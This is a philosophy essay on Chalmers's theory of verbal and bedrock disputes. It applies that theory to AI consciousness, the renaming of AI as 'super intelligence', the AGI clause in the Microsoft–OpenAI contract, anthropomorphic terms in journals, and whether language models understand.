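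Because English has so many words, Chalmers expects vocabulary exhaustion to be rare. He thinks it happens only with words for especially basic concepts, such as the moral "ought", "conscious" and "exist".

### Disputes that reach bedrock

Suppose a Kantian and a consequentialist disagree about whether it is right to tell a lie that would spare someone great pain. The Kantian thinks an act is right if it respects certain duties, including a duty not to lie, and the consequentialist thinks an act is right if it has the best consequences. They bar the word "right", and call acts of the first kind right1 and acts of the second kind right2. Both accept that the lie is right2 and not right1, but they still disagree about whether people ought to perform right1 acts. This is little progress, since "ought" is so close in meaning to "right", and they can bar "ought" in the same way. Once they have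 barred every moral word, they agree on everything they can still say about the lie, such as who would hear it and how much pain it would prevent. Yet whether to tell it seems as open a question as before.

Chalmers thinks their dispute is a bedrock dispute rather than a verbal one. A bedrock dispute is a substantive dispute that the parties cannot restate in more basic terms, and a bedrock concept is one that gives rise to such disputes.

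His second example is a dispute about whether mice are conscious. If the parties bar the word "conscious", they can still argue about whether mice have experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse. These phrases make the question clearer, but they belong to the same family of terms as "conscious". Once the whole family is barred, the parties may agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether the mouse feels anything.

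The third example comes from metaphysics. Some philosophers hold that there are no tables, only particles arranged in the shape of a table. Their opponents think that tables exist too. The two sides can introduce "exists1", which applies only to things without parts, and "exists2", which applies to a table whenever there are particles arranged like one. They then agree that tables exist2 and do not exist1, but they insist that they still disagree about whether tables exist. This example is the least secure of the three, because Chalmers says only that there is a residual dispute "according to the parties", and he notes that Hirsch considers many disputes of this kind verbal.

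A dispute can be bedrock with respect to one word and not another. If two people disagree about whether an animal is conscious because one takes it for a mouse and the other for a clockwork toy, they can state that disagreement without the word "mouse". The parties to a bedrock dispute may also still have arguments to offer. One person may believe that mice are conscious because of how they behave when hurt, while another denies that they behave that way. Studying mice could then end the dispute. But for anyone who thinks that experience is more than behaviour, the behaviour is only evidence of consciousness, and describing it does not explain what the two people disagree about.

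Chalmers also distinguishes bedrock concepts from the fundamental ingredients of the world. Some materialists think that consciousness is a physical process in the brain, but that our concept of it is bedrock and we can't explain that concept in physical terms. Conversely, a particle's spin may be a fundamental property, even though people can restate a dispute about it as one about what the particle does.

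### Why "car" and "physicalism" do not qualify

If any word could be bedrock, nobody would ever have to admit that a dispute was verbal. Chalmers says that people can play the "bedrock" card "only rarely", and his plainest counterexample is "car". Suppose two people agree about a vehicle's wheels, engine, weight and seats, and about who may drive it and where, but disagree about whether it is a car. It would be absurd for one of them to say that they disagree about a further fact too basic to put into other words.

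"Physicalism" is a harder case, because a dispute about it can look like the dispute about whether mice have experiences. Two philosophers might bar the word, agree about everything they can state without it, and say they still disagree about whether physicalism is true. One of them might then claim that the concept of physicalism is bedrock, but Chalmers finds this implausible. If both know whether everything depends on the properties that a completed physics would describe, and whether any of those properties are mental, it is hard to see what more either could learn about the world by finding out which thesis deserves the name. By contrast, someone who knew all about a mouse's brain and behaviour might still seem not to know whether the mouse had experiences.

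This contrast depends on a judgement about what someone would still have to learn, and Chalmers admits that he has no foolproof way of identifying bedrock concepts. Philosophers have some evidence that a concept is bedrock if they keep using it to analyse other concepts but cannot analyse it, or if nobody can find a more basic dispute beneath the disputes about it. Both signs are fallible, because the right analysis may not have occurred to anyone yet. His tentative list of bedrock concepts includes negation, relative location, "I" and "now", as well as his three main examples.

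### Could an AI system be conscious?

Chalmers's reasoning about mice also applies to AI systems. Some disagreement about whether they are conscious is plainly verbal. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and controlling behaviour, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. It describes current AI systems as having increasingly sophisticated forms of access consciousness. One person may call a language model conscious because it uses what someone told it earlier to work out an answer, while another says it is not conscious because it feels nothing. If they bar the word "conscious", they may find that they agree on both claims.

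Replacing "conscious" with "sentient" would not help much. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some writers use the two words as synonyms, while others reserve "sentient" for beings that have feelings such as pleasure and pain.

The dispute about experience is much harder to restate. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* ties it closely to computational functionalism, the view that a system's computational organisation determines whether it is conscious. This helps identify which theory to argue about. But nobody can state that theory without the word "conscious" or a closely related word, so arguing about the theory instead does not put the dispute in more basic terms.

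Physical evidence does not settle whether AI is conscious. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) lists the positions of prominent people in the debate, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks current AI may already have subjective experience, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks ordinary computation is not enough. Penrose holds that consciousness requires quantum processes in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells. People can argue about whether these processes occur in the brain without mentioning consciousness, and the answer might change someone's mind about AI. But a person who knew exactly which quantum processes a computer lacked could still ask whether it had experiences.

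Suppose engineers publish a complete functional description of some future AI system, covering what it can tell apart, what it reports about its own states and what thoughts it has about them, and everyone accepts the description. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), many philosophers, especially those who reject functionalism, think that even a complete functional description would leave out experience. Chalmers, who calls himself a phenomenal realist, thinks that a substantive question would remain. Daniel Dennett argued that once we have answered the functional questions, any further question about consciousness is empty. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* lists him among those who think conscious machines are possible in principle, but on his view the engineers' description would already contain everything there is to know about whether this system was conscious.

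Whether a dispute about this system is verbal depends on who is having it. If two phenomenal realists disagree about whether the system has experiences, both will consider their dispute substantive and probably bedrock. Two followers of Dennett might disagree because one calls a system conscious only if it has thoughts about its own states, while the other does not require this. Since they agree about what the system does, their own theory implies that their dispute is verbal. If a realist argues with a follower of Dennett, the realist will say that they have reached bedrock and the follower will say that nothing is left to disagree about, so they will also disagree about whether their dispute is verbal.

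The method of elimination cannot decide between a realist about consciousness and a follower of Dennett, because both expect it to have the same result. Once they have barred "conscious", "experience" and "what it is like", neither can state a disagreement about the AI system. The realist concludes that they have run out of words for their disagreement, while the follower of Dennett concludes that they agree. They have to argue instead about whether the concept of consciousness is bedrock, meaning so basic that disputes involving it can't be restated in more basic terms. Chalmers suggests reading the standard arguments about consciousness as arguments about that question.

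One of these arguments is that we seem able to imagine a system that does everything a conscious being does but has no experiences, which suggests that a functional description does not settle whether the system has experiences. Another is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees red for the first time, she seems to learn something. Sassarini (2025), in *Frege Puzzles in Metaphysical Debates*, defends the physicalist reply that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. This reply would protect physicalism, but it does not show that the concept of consciousness can be explained in functional terms. A materialist could accept it and still hold that the concept is bedrock.

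Illusionists reject the realist's question more directly, because they hold that phenomenal consciousness does not exist (*From cacophony to hierarchy*, 2026). The illusionist Keith Frankish accepts that people have experiences with "quasi-phenomenal" properties, which are functional properties that we mistake for a special felt quality when we look inward. An illusionist can therefore ask whether an AI system could have such properties without using the realist's words. The realist will reply that this changes the subject, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* reports Chalmers's objection that being under the illusion of pain is itself an experience.

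Chalmers warns against inferring that well-informed people must mean different things by "conscious" because they disagree deeply about what is conscious. He imagines two communities, both thoughtful and familiar with the science. One says only humans are conscious, and the other says flies are conscious too. If "conscious" were like "car", so large a difference in use would suggest a difference in meaning. But if the concept is bedrock, both communities may have the same concept, and one may be wrong about flies.

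### "But which one is really X?"

Chalmers treats the question of which candidate is *really* freedom, or really a planet, as one about how people use a word. But some philosophers think that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as how experts use it. They can say that "Is Pluto a planet?" is a question about Pluto, and that it may have a correct answer that neither party knows and that is worth having.

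Chalmers grants that there may be a correct answer but denies that it would add anything important to what the parties know. Suppose they introduce "planet1" and "planet2" for two definitions, and know that Pluto satisfies only the first. Learning which definition goes with "planet" would then teach them nothing more about Pluto itself. He calls it "fetishistic" to place great value on this extra knowledge for its own sake. His argument depends on how much the parties already know. A child who hears that whales are not fish may learn that they breathe air, but Ishmael would not, because he already knew that whales have lungs.

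An opponent may object that a dispute about planets should not be called verbal, because its subject is planets rather than words. In a footnote to the later version of his article, Chalmers offers to call such disputes "schmerbal" instead. He cares whether they are pointless in the way the squirrel dispute is, and that doesn't depend on the label.

Sassarini extends the objection by imagining a fisherman and a biologist who disagree about whether whales are fish, though they agree that whales live in water and have backbones, warm blood and lungs. On Chalmers's account, they disagree about what "fish" means. Sassarini replies that they may disagree about what it is to be a fish, and disagree about the word only as a result. She compares them to two philosophers of mind who disagree about what "pain" refers to because one thinks that pain is a certain physical state and the other thinks that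 it is any state with the right causes and effects.

Sassarini's clearest scientific example is whether polar bears and brown bears are one species. Polar bears may have split from ancestral brown bears about 500,000 years ago, and the two now differ in form, behaviour and genes, but they can still interbreed and produce fertile offspring. The answer depends on whether interbreeding or evolutionary history matters more. Sassarini points out that a dictionary could not settle this, and that one way of classifying animals may explain more than another.

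Sassarini is right that the dispute about bears could be substantive, but the method of elimination can show this. The biologists can bar the word "species" and ask which grouping better explains the animals' traits. If they disagree about that, they have found a substantive dispute, as Chalmers's advice to look at roles would also lead them to expect. The fisherman and the biologist can do the same with "fish". If they agree about what each grouping explains and still argue, it is much harder to see what is left for them to discover. Sassarini allows that when neither definition gives a better theory, as may be true of "bachelor", the dispute might be verbal in a sense.

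Sassarini also answers the charge that the fisherman and the biologist already agree about everything relevant, using a puzzle from the logician Gottlob Frege. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, yet someone can believe that Hesperus is bright without seeming to believe that Phosphorus is. Similarly, even if to be a fish just is to be an aquatic vertebrate, two people might agree that whales are aquatic vertebrates and disagree about whether they are fish. Some theories of belief imply that, in that case, anyone who believes whales are aquatic vertebrates also believes they are fish. Sassarini replies that these theories imply the same hidden agreement in perfectly good disputes. Suppose Jack sees a man in the distance and says, "That's John!", and Jill says that it isn't. If Jack is right, then on these theories his sentence expresses the same proposition as "John is John",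 which Jill accepts.

This shows that people can agree on a proposition, in the technical sense, and still have something worth arguing about. But the method of elimination tests whether the parties can find another sentence that one accepts and the other rejects, not whether they agree on a proposition in that sense. Jack and Jill can easily find such a sentence. If they bar the name "John", they will still disagree about whether the man in the distance is the friend they had lunch with yesterday. There may be no such sentence for the fisherman and the biologist, and in that case the comparison with Jack and Jill does not show that their dispute is more than verbal.

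### Doubts about basic concepts

A holist, in Chalmers's sense, accepts that some disputes are verbal but denies that any concepts are more basic than others. The holist sees words as a web in which people can explain any word through its neighbours. Chalmers thinks a dispute about whether a mouse is conscious is more basic than one about whether it can see, in the sense of having visual experiences. The holist thinks one could just as well use the second to clarify the first, or use "murder" to clarify "ought". On this view, the method has no natural point at which to stop barring words.

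Chalmers admits he has no conclusive argument against holism. But a holist can still use the method and recognise vocabulary exhaustion by looking at families of words. Even if no moral word is more basic than the rest, the Kantian and the consequentialist cannot state their disagreement without some moral word. Likewise, a holist who is also a phenomenal realist will say that nobody can state the dispute about AI consciousness without some word for experience. Accepting holism therefore does not settle the dispute between the realist and Dennett.

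A reviewer suggested to Chalmers that a holist might call a dispute verbal when it makes little difference to the rest of the web of belief. Chalmers doubts this would work, because some verbal disputes affect many linked words and some substantive disputes affect very few. For instance, anyone who starts calling whales fish must also say that some fish have lungs and suckle their young, although none of this changes what they believe about whales.

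Cohnitz has the opposite worry, that Chalmers makes it too easy to call a dispute substantive. He takes an example from another of Chalmers's papers, in which there are two apples on a table. Humans say there are exactly two objects there, while Martians count the pair as a further object and say there are three. They could agree that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But Cohnitz imagines that they go on disagreeing about how many objects there *really* are, because each species has its own basic concept of existence and cannot acquire the other's. He argues that their dispute would count as substantive by Chalmers's standards, even though they are only talking past each other.

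Cohnitz calls this a deep conceptual disagreement. Reasonable people can resolve a shallow one by distinguishing the meanings involved, but the parties to a deep one cannot grasp the distinction they would need. Since philosophers usually argue about fundamental notions, Cohnitz thinks Chalmers lets their disputes "off the hook too easily".

Part of this criticism is mistaken, because Chalmers does not take vocabulary exhaustion to prove that a dispute is substantive. But he also describes bedrock concepts as "concept magnets", meaning that people can share one even if they reason with it very differently. If existence is such a concept, the humans and the Martians may share it, in which case one side has miscounted. Cohnitz describes another possibility, that the two sides have different basic concepts of existence. Barring words can neither rule this out nor establish it, and Cohnitz accepts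 that anyone who thinks disputes about existence are merely conceptual needs independent evidence. Similarly, two realists arguing about AI might have different basic concepts of experience without being able to tell.

### When the parties find the wrong dispute

The parties can also go wrong when they find a sentence to disagree about. In a footnote, Chalmers describes two people, Jo and Mo, whose dispute is wholly verbal but who find a substantive dispute beside it. He states the case with letters as placeholders, but an invented medical example has the same structure. Jo says a new drug works against an infection, and Mo says it doesn't. By "works", Jo means that the drug relieves the symptoms, and Mo means that it cures the infection. Both expect it to relieve the symptoms without curing the infection, so their dispute is verbal.

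They also disagree about whether the drug kills bacteria. Jo thinks it kills some, but too few to cure the infection, and that no drug could relieve these symptoms without killing bacteria. Mo thinks it kills none and relieves the symptoms by reducing swelling, but that any drug that did kill the bacteria would cure the infection. The table shows what would happen if they came to agree about whether the drug kills bacteria.

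| If both came to believe that | Jo would say | Mo would say |
|---|---|---|
| the drug kills bacteria | It works, because it relieves the symptoms | It works, because it will cure the infection |
| the drug does not kill bacteria | It doesn't work, because it won't relieve the symptoms | It doesn't work, because it won't cure the infection |

Whichever way the parties settled the dispute about bacteria, they would end up both accepting or both rejecting "the drug works". This meets both of Chalmers's conditions, so the dispute about bacteria counts as part of the dispute about whether the drug works, even though the latter arose wholly from the word "works". Chalmers bans links that depend on the meaning of a word, but that does not exclude this case, because the link depends on medicine. He replies that such cases are uncommon, since the parties must disagree both about a fact and about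 what that fact is evidence for.

Vermeulen finds other faults in the same two conditions. She thinks the first is too strong, as the Oswald case suggested, and would keep only the second. But the result would then depend on the wording of the dispute. If the parties argue about whether Oswald "had help" and whether an accomplice "fired", the first condition holds and the second fails, although the disagreement is the same. The looser condition in Chalmers's slides avoids this.

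Vermeulen's next objection is harder to answer. Suppose Hanna, who took Muriel's "beamer" to mean a BMW rather than a projector, believes that John has bought neither. Their dispute is then partly substantive, because they disagree about the projector. But even if they agreed that John had bought a projector, Hanna would still be right to reject the sentence "John has bought a beamer", since in English a beamer is a BMW. By Chalmers's conditions, the disagreement about the projector is therefore not part of their dispute. Vermeulen suggests looking at what each speaker meant to convey, though she is not sure how the details would work. In practice, Muriel and Hanna can ask each other what they meant, and will then notice that they disagree about the projector.

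Vermeulen's main complaint is that barring a word may end one conversation but leave the wider debate as confused as before. She imagines two philosophers who disagree about whether the victims of terrorism are always non-combatants. One defines terrorism as political violence against non-combatants. The other defines it as political violence against some people that is meant to frighten many more. They agree about the victims of both kinds of violence, so their dispute is wholly verbal, and they can end it by barring "terrorism". But other people will keep using the word in both ways, and nobody will have decided which kind of violence the debate should be about. Vermeulen calls such disputes "vital" and recommends revising the word's meaning to suit the debate's purposes.

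She is right that the method does not determine what a word ought to mean. But its result for the two philosophers is still correct, because they did agree about the violence. Once they know this, they can discuss much more clearly which definition would be more useful.

### Two errors and how to avoid them

Someone who uses the method can dismiss a real dispute as verbal, most likely when the parties or a bystander stop looking for a disagreement too early or bar too many words. One safeguard is to check whether the parties still have the words to state a disagreement. Ruth and Owen had plenty left after they barred "programming", so their failure to find a disagreement was some evidence that the dispute was verbal. The same failure was very weak evidence in the case of the Kantian and the consequentialist, who had no moral words left. It also helps to let the parties search for themselves,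 because an onlooker who thinks they agree about everything relevant may have overlooked what one of them cares about most.

The opposite error is to treat a verbal dispute as real, which people can do by calling a concept bedrock whenever they can't state their disagreement without it. Anyone who calls a concept bedrock should be able to say what a person who knew all the other facts would still not know. A phenomenal realist can answer that such a person would not know whether the AI system feels anything. Dennett would have rejected this answer, but it does meet the requirement, and nobody can give a similar one for "car".

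People can also make this error when they find a real disagreement, as Jo and Mo did, and assume they had been arguing about it all along. They can guard against this by replacing the disputed word with what each of them meant by it. Jo and Mo would then see that they both expect the drug to relieve the symptoms and that neither expects it to cure the infection. They could stop arguing about whether it "works" and test whether it kills bacteria.

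## Disputes about words that matter in their own right

Jo and Mo can give up the word "works" without losing anything. But suppose an insurer has promised to pay for any drug that "works" against the infection. Jo and Mo still agree that the drug relieves the symptoms without curing the infection, so their dispute is still verbal. However, a patient's bill now depends on what "works" means, and they can't drop the word because it is in the insurance policy.

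Chalmers gives other examples besides the use of "murder" in court. One is marriage, since people's lives can depend on whether the law counts their relationship as one. Another is a Monty Python sketch in which a man pays five pounds for an argument and protests that he is getting only contradiction. The customer and the man he paid may disagree only about what counts as an argument, but they have to settle that to know whether the customer got what he paid for.

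Words also carry praise and blame. Two officials might agree about everything an interrogator did to a prisoner but disagree about whether it was torture. A philosopher could distinguish two senses of "torture" and show that the officials accept the same facts. But if a community starts calling the act torture, its attitude toward the act may change a great deal. The officials therefore still face the practical question of what people ought to count as torture.

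### The ethics of terminology

Chalmers calls questions about what an expression ought to mean "the ethics of terminology", a phrase he takes from Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who founded pragmatism. In 1903 Peirce proposed that anyone who introduces a new concept in science or philosophy should name it, and that others should then keep that name for that concept. When other writers stretched "pragmatism" to cover views he did not hold, Peirce renamed his own doctrine "pragmaticism", which he called "ugly enough to be safe from kidnappers".

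The accepted meaning of a word affects which concepts real people notice, which questions they can easily raise and which conclusions they jump to, though Chalmers grants that ideal thinkers might not care which word goes with which concept. For example, someone might think that the phrase "free will" helps us judge actions fairly, and reserve it for freedom1, the ability to do what one wants. Someone else might think that the phrase mainly serves to justify harsh punishment, reserve it for freedom2, the ability to ultimately originate one's choices, and then deny that anyone has free will. These two could agree about everything people are able to do and still have a good reason to argue about how to use the phrase.

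Chalmers calls the dispute about whether Pluto is a planet "manifestly verbal". He thinks it is best understood as a debate about whether the word "planet" should include Pluto, given the word's roles in science and culture. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, a more massive body beyond Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, it was hard to see why Eris was not, and more such bodies were likely to turn up. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough gravity to make itself nearly round, and have cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition, so it no longer counted as a planet, though nobody had learned anything about Pluto from the vote.

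Astronomers can give reasons on either side of that debate. Those who study how solar systems form want a word for the bodies that dominate their orbits. Geologists may prefer a word for all round bodies, and teachers want a list short enough for children to learn. Facts can also affect the choice. If surveys found two hundred round bodies beyond Neptune, the geologists' definition would suit teachers much less well.

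Chalmers's other model is the work of the philosopher Sally Haslanger. Her approach, which she calls "ameliorative", is to ask what we want a concept for and then which meaning would best serve that purpose. In *Gender and Race* (2000), Haslanger wants concepts that help identify and fight injustice. She proposes that a woman is, roughly, someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that others take as signs of a female role in reproduction. This is far from ordinary usage. It implies that a female person whom nobody subordinated would not be a woman, and Haslanger accepts that feminism should aim at a world without women in this sense.

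The philosopher Katharine Jenkins objected in 2016 that Haslanger's definition leaves out some trans women, because other people do not perceive them as female. She shares Haslanger's aim of fighting injustice, but argues that a definition that excludes these women serves that aim badly. The two can agree about how society treats everyone concerned, so their disagreement is about what a word should mean. It is still substantive, because one definition may help a movement against injustice more than another.

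### Disagreeing without a shared meaning

People rarely announce that they are arguing about what a word should mean. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell discuss an example from the philosopher Peter Ludlow. On a sports radio programme, people argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. One side said Secretariat was an athlete, and the other said a horse could not be one. Both sides knew how fast the horse had run. Plunkett and Sundell call such an exchange a metalinguistic negotiation, in which each side uses a word in a certain way to argue for how it ought to be used.

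Plunkett and Sundell use such cases to argue that when one person says "that is wrong" and another says "it isn't", they can really disagree without meaning the same thing by "wrong". Many philosophers infer from the disagreement that the meaning must be shared. On Plunkett and Sundell's account, two people disagree when they accept things that nobody could rationally accept together. These things may be plans or preferences as well as beliefs, and they need not be what the sentences literally mean.

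Suppose one radio caller says that the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete, and another says he was not. The first uses "athlete" for any creature that excels in physical contests, and the second uses it only for people who do. Both statements are then literally true, and they are compatible. But the first caller wants us to give horses the honour that goes with the word, and the second wants us to keep that honour for people. Nobody can consistently want both, so the callers disagree even though they mean different things by "athlete".

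Plunkett and Sundell give waterboarding as a more serious example. One speaker follows the UN definition of torture, which covers severe suffering that officials inflict to get information or to punish. The other follows a narrower standard from the US Justice Department under President George W. Bush, which required pain like that of organ failure or death. Even if they agree about what waterboarding does to a prisoner, they disagree about whether it deserves the condemnation that goes with "torture".

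Chalmers could accept most of this. He too says that questions about what a word ought to mean are "certainly substantive", and that the answers may depend on our purposes and values. He would call the argument about Secretariat verbal, while Plunkett and Sundell stress that it expresses a real disagreement, and both descriptions can be true.

Chalmers's account and Plunkett and Sundell's account differ on what the callers were arguing about. If the callers stop using the word "athlete", they can still disagree about whether a horse deserves that kind of honour. On Chalmers's account, this disagreement is not part of the original dispute. It bears on "Secretariat was an athlete" only through a claim about how people should use "athlete", and he excludes such links. On Plunkett and Sundell's account, the callers were disagreeing about this all along. Chalmers's exclusion works well for Fozzy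 and Guido, but in the racehorse case it sets aside what the callers care about most.

Chalmers thinks that when philosophers are arguing about the word "freedom", they should refer to the word explicitly and say whether they are describing how it is used or recommending how to use it. Plunkett and Sundell, by contrast, see nothing defective in negotiating a word's meaning by using it, and think that speakers may do so without realising it. Their diagnosis is hard to check because speakers may sincerely deny that they are arguing about a word. Telling both parties that they use the word differently helps to test the diagnosis. Fozzy and Guido would then stop arguing at once, while the radio callers would probably carry on.

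Chalmers's advice is safer when readers may mistake a recommendation for a discovery. Someone who calls AI a "normal" technology, or calls a gradual takeoff "smooth" instead of "slow", may be describing what will happen, recommending a way of thinking about it, or both.

### Asking what the word would change

Chalmers suggests asking "what turns on this?" of any dispute that may be verbal. To make the question more precise, we first find out what the parties agree about without the disputed word. Then, holding those facts fixed, we compare what would happen if everyone concerned applied the word to the case with what would happen if nobody did. If the only difference is which sentences people say, as with the squirrel, the dispute is merely verbal. If someone would owe money, lose a right, or judge or expect something different, the dispute matters and the parties should argue about that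 difference.

How the two sides should argue depends on what the word is used for. In the dispute about the insurance policy, they need to find out what the insurer agreed to pay for, even if a different agreement would have been wiser. In the dispute about Secretariat, there is no agreement to consult, so they have to argue about whether a horse should have the honour. Chalmers's article predates the three AI cases that follow, so the verdicts on them come from applying his question and are not his own.

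### An order to say "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. It requires the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), agencies must also "not acknowledge" the old terms wherever the order applies.

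The order defines the new term, "Super Intelligence", as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that this means any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. A spam filter therefore counts as Super Intelligence, although in the technology industry "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

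Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, rejects the new usage. He said Congress would not say "SI" unless it meant a frontier language model close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence". Trump says of the technology, "It's not artificial, it's super." The two may disagree about how capable the best models are, but they could agree about every existing system, including spam filters, and still disagree about what to call them, so their dispute is at least largely verbal.

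The new name changes very little in law. It leaves existing legal definitions as they were for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?* and the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Old rules, contracts and grants are exempt (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to enact. If Congress adopted a new definition, the choice of words could determine which systems a law covers.

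The name has more effect outside the law. Trump had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". A name that praises a technology may make people less willing to restrict it.

The new usage can also make warnings harder to follow. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The industry uses "superintelligence" to mean something that would surpass human abilities, but in the order's sense of the word, his ban would cover spam filters. The linguist Tony Thorne asked two chatbots which name they preferred, and one of the answers in Thorne (2026), *Intelligence(s) rebranded*, was that the new term can make a prediction sound like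 a description of the present.

The dispute is therefore not merely verbal. Trump's complaint about "artificial" is the right kind of reason for changing the name, since a misleading name is worth replacing. But his replacement breaks Peirce's rule because people already needed that word for something else. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", which at least keeps the two ideas separate.

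### A contract that turned on "AGI"

Far more money depended on the word "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence covering only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

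Lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft could agree about which tasks a new model can do, how well it does them and how much it earns, and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Under the original terms, Microsoft would have had no right to use the model if it were AGI, so neither company could have ignored the question, though it may well be as empty as the one Knoll discusses about whether the pope is a bachelor.

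The companies also seem to have used more than one definition. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive. Suppose a model does most paid work better than people, but competition keeps its price too low for it ever to earn that much profit. It would be AGI under the charter but not under the reported agreement.

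In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed AGI. The terms settled who would apply the word, which is useful when a lot of money depends on a vague term, but the panel would still need some definition of AGI.

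The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. In effect, the companies applied the method of elimination by replacing a contested word with dates and a sum of money. The same two lawyers could still argue about whether a model is AGI, but the answer would no longer affect those payments or that licence.

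### Should journals forbid human terms?

Journals also regulate words. Many in psychology and related fields require authors to follow the *Publication Manual* of the American Psychological Association, which tells writers not to attribute human characteristics to animals or inanimate sources. For example, writers should call rats that share a cage "pairs", not "couples". A journal that applied this rule strictly to language models would bar authors from writing that a model "believes", "wants" or "deceives".

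Two reviewers might agree about every result in a paper but disagree about whether the authors may say that a model "believes" something. If the word stays in, readers may expect the model to act on the belief in other situations, as a person would, and journalists may repeat the word without the authors' qualifications. So the reviewers' dispute is not merely verbal, even if they expect the same behaviour from the model.

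The computer scientist Drew McDermott made the classic case for restraint in naming in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). He complained that programmers who called a procedure "UNDERSTAND" misled others and, above all, themselves. He suggested they give it a meaningless name such as "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that the procedure understood. This is close to the method of elimination, and it puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to use the flattering word.

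The evidence that describing AI in human terms misleads the public is weaker than one might expect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga, Zukerman and colleagues (2024) gave 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, with some people reading human terms and others neutral ones. Overall, the human terms did not increase trust in the products, though the effects varied with the product and the reader's age. This counts against a general claim that such language creates trust, but it doesn't show how reviewers or journalists read a scientific paper.

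One argument against banning human terms is that a ban may decide a scientific question by editorial rule. An editor who forbids "believes" because models have no beliefs is taking a position in an open dispute. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) argue in *Understanding Large Language Models* that critics of human terms often reason too simply when they conclude, from a model's simple training objective, that it only repeats memorised patterns. Journals that banned the human terms but allowed "memorised patterns" would replace one loaded description with another.

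A permanent ban could also cause vocabulary exhaustion. If a whole field banned "believes" and all related words, researchers could no longer say that they disagreed about whether models have beliefs.

A similar dispute arose in the study of animals. Jane Goodall recalled that when she submitted her first scientific paper on chimpanzees, the editor changed "he" and "she" to "it". She changed them back, and few biologists would now side with the editor. This precedent only partly supports using human terms for language models. Chimpanzees and people share ancestors, which is a reason to expect similar behaviour to have similar causes. A language model learns from human writing, so it could produce the same sentences as someone who holds a belief, but from quite different causes.

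Journals would do better to let authors use a human term if they state what they observed and what the term adds. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment that shows how this could work. In a standard test story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the question is what that person thinks is inside. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, often failed to take this into account. Other researchers later found that models made far fewer such errors when told explicitly that the person could see through the bag.

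An author could write that the models "track what the person believes", as long as they also report that the models' answers changed when the story made clear what the person could see. A reviewer who dislikes the phrase could then ignore it and still know what the researchers found. The reviewer could also ask for another test, such as a story in which the bag is transparent but the person is blindfolded.

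## Do language models understand?

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, split almost evenly on this question in 2022. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked survey respondents whether they agreed that "some generative model trained only on text" could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Among those who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, give this as the split among all 480 respondents, but Michael and colleagues counted only the 327 who had co-authored at least two recent papers in the field.

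The phrase "in some non-trivial sense" leaves room for verbal disagreement, because each respondent had to decide which senses are trivial. Suppose two respondents have exactly the same expectations of a future model. They think it will translate novels and answer questions about them, but have no experiences. One agrees with the claim because she thinks translating a novel takes understanding in a non-trivial sense, while the other disagrees because she thinks understanding without experience is trivial.

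Michael and colleagues chose not to define "understand". They told respondents to answer according to how they thought the community should use the word, so the survey partly measured opinions about usage. Two results suggest that respondents meant different things by the word. Agreement rose to 67% when the model could also learn from images and other data, so for some respondents understanding depended on access to more than text. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests can measure understanding, so some respondents who thought a model could understand language must have doubted that its written answers would show it.

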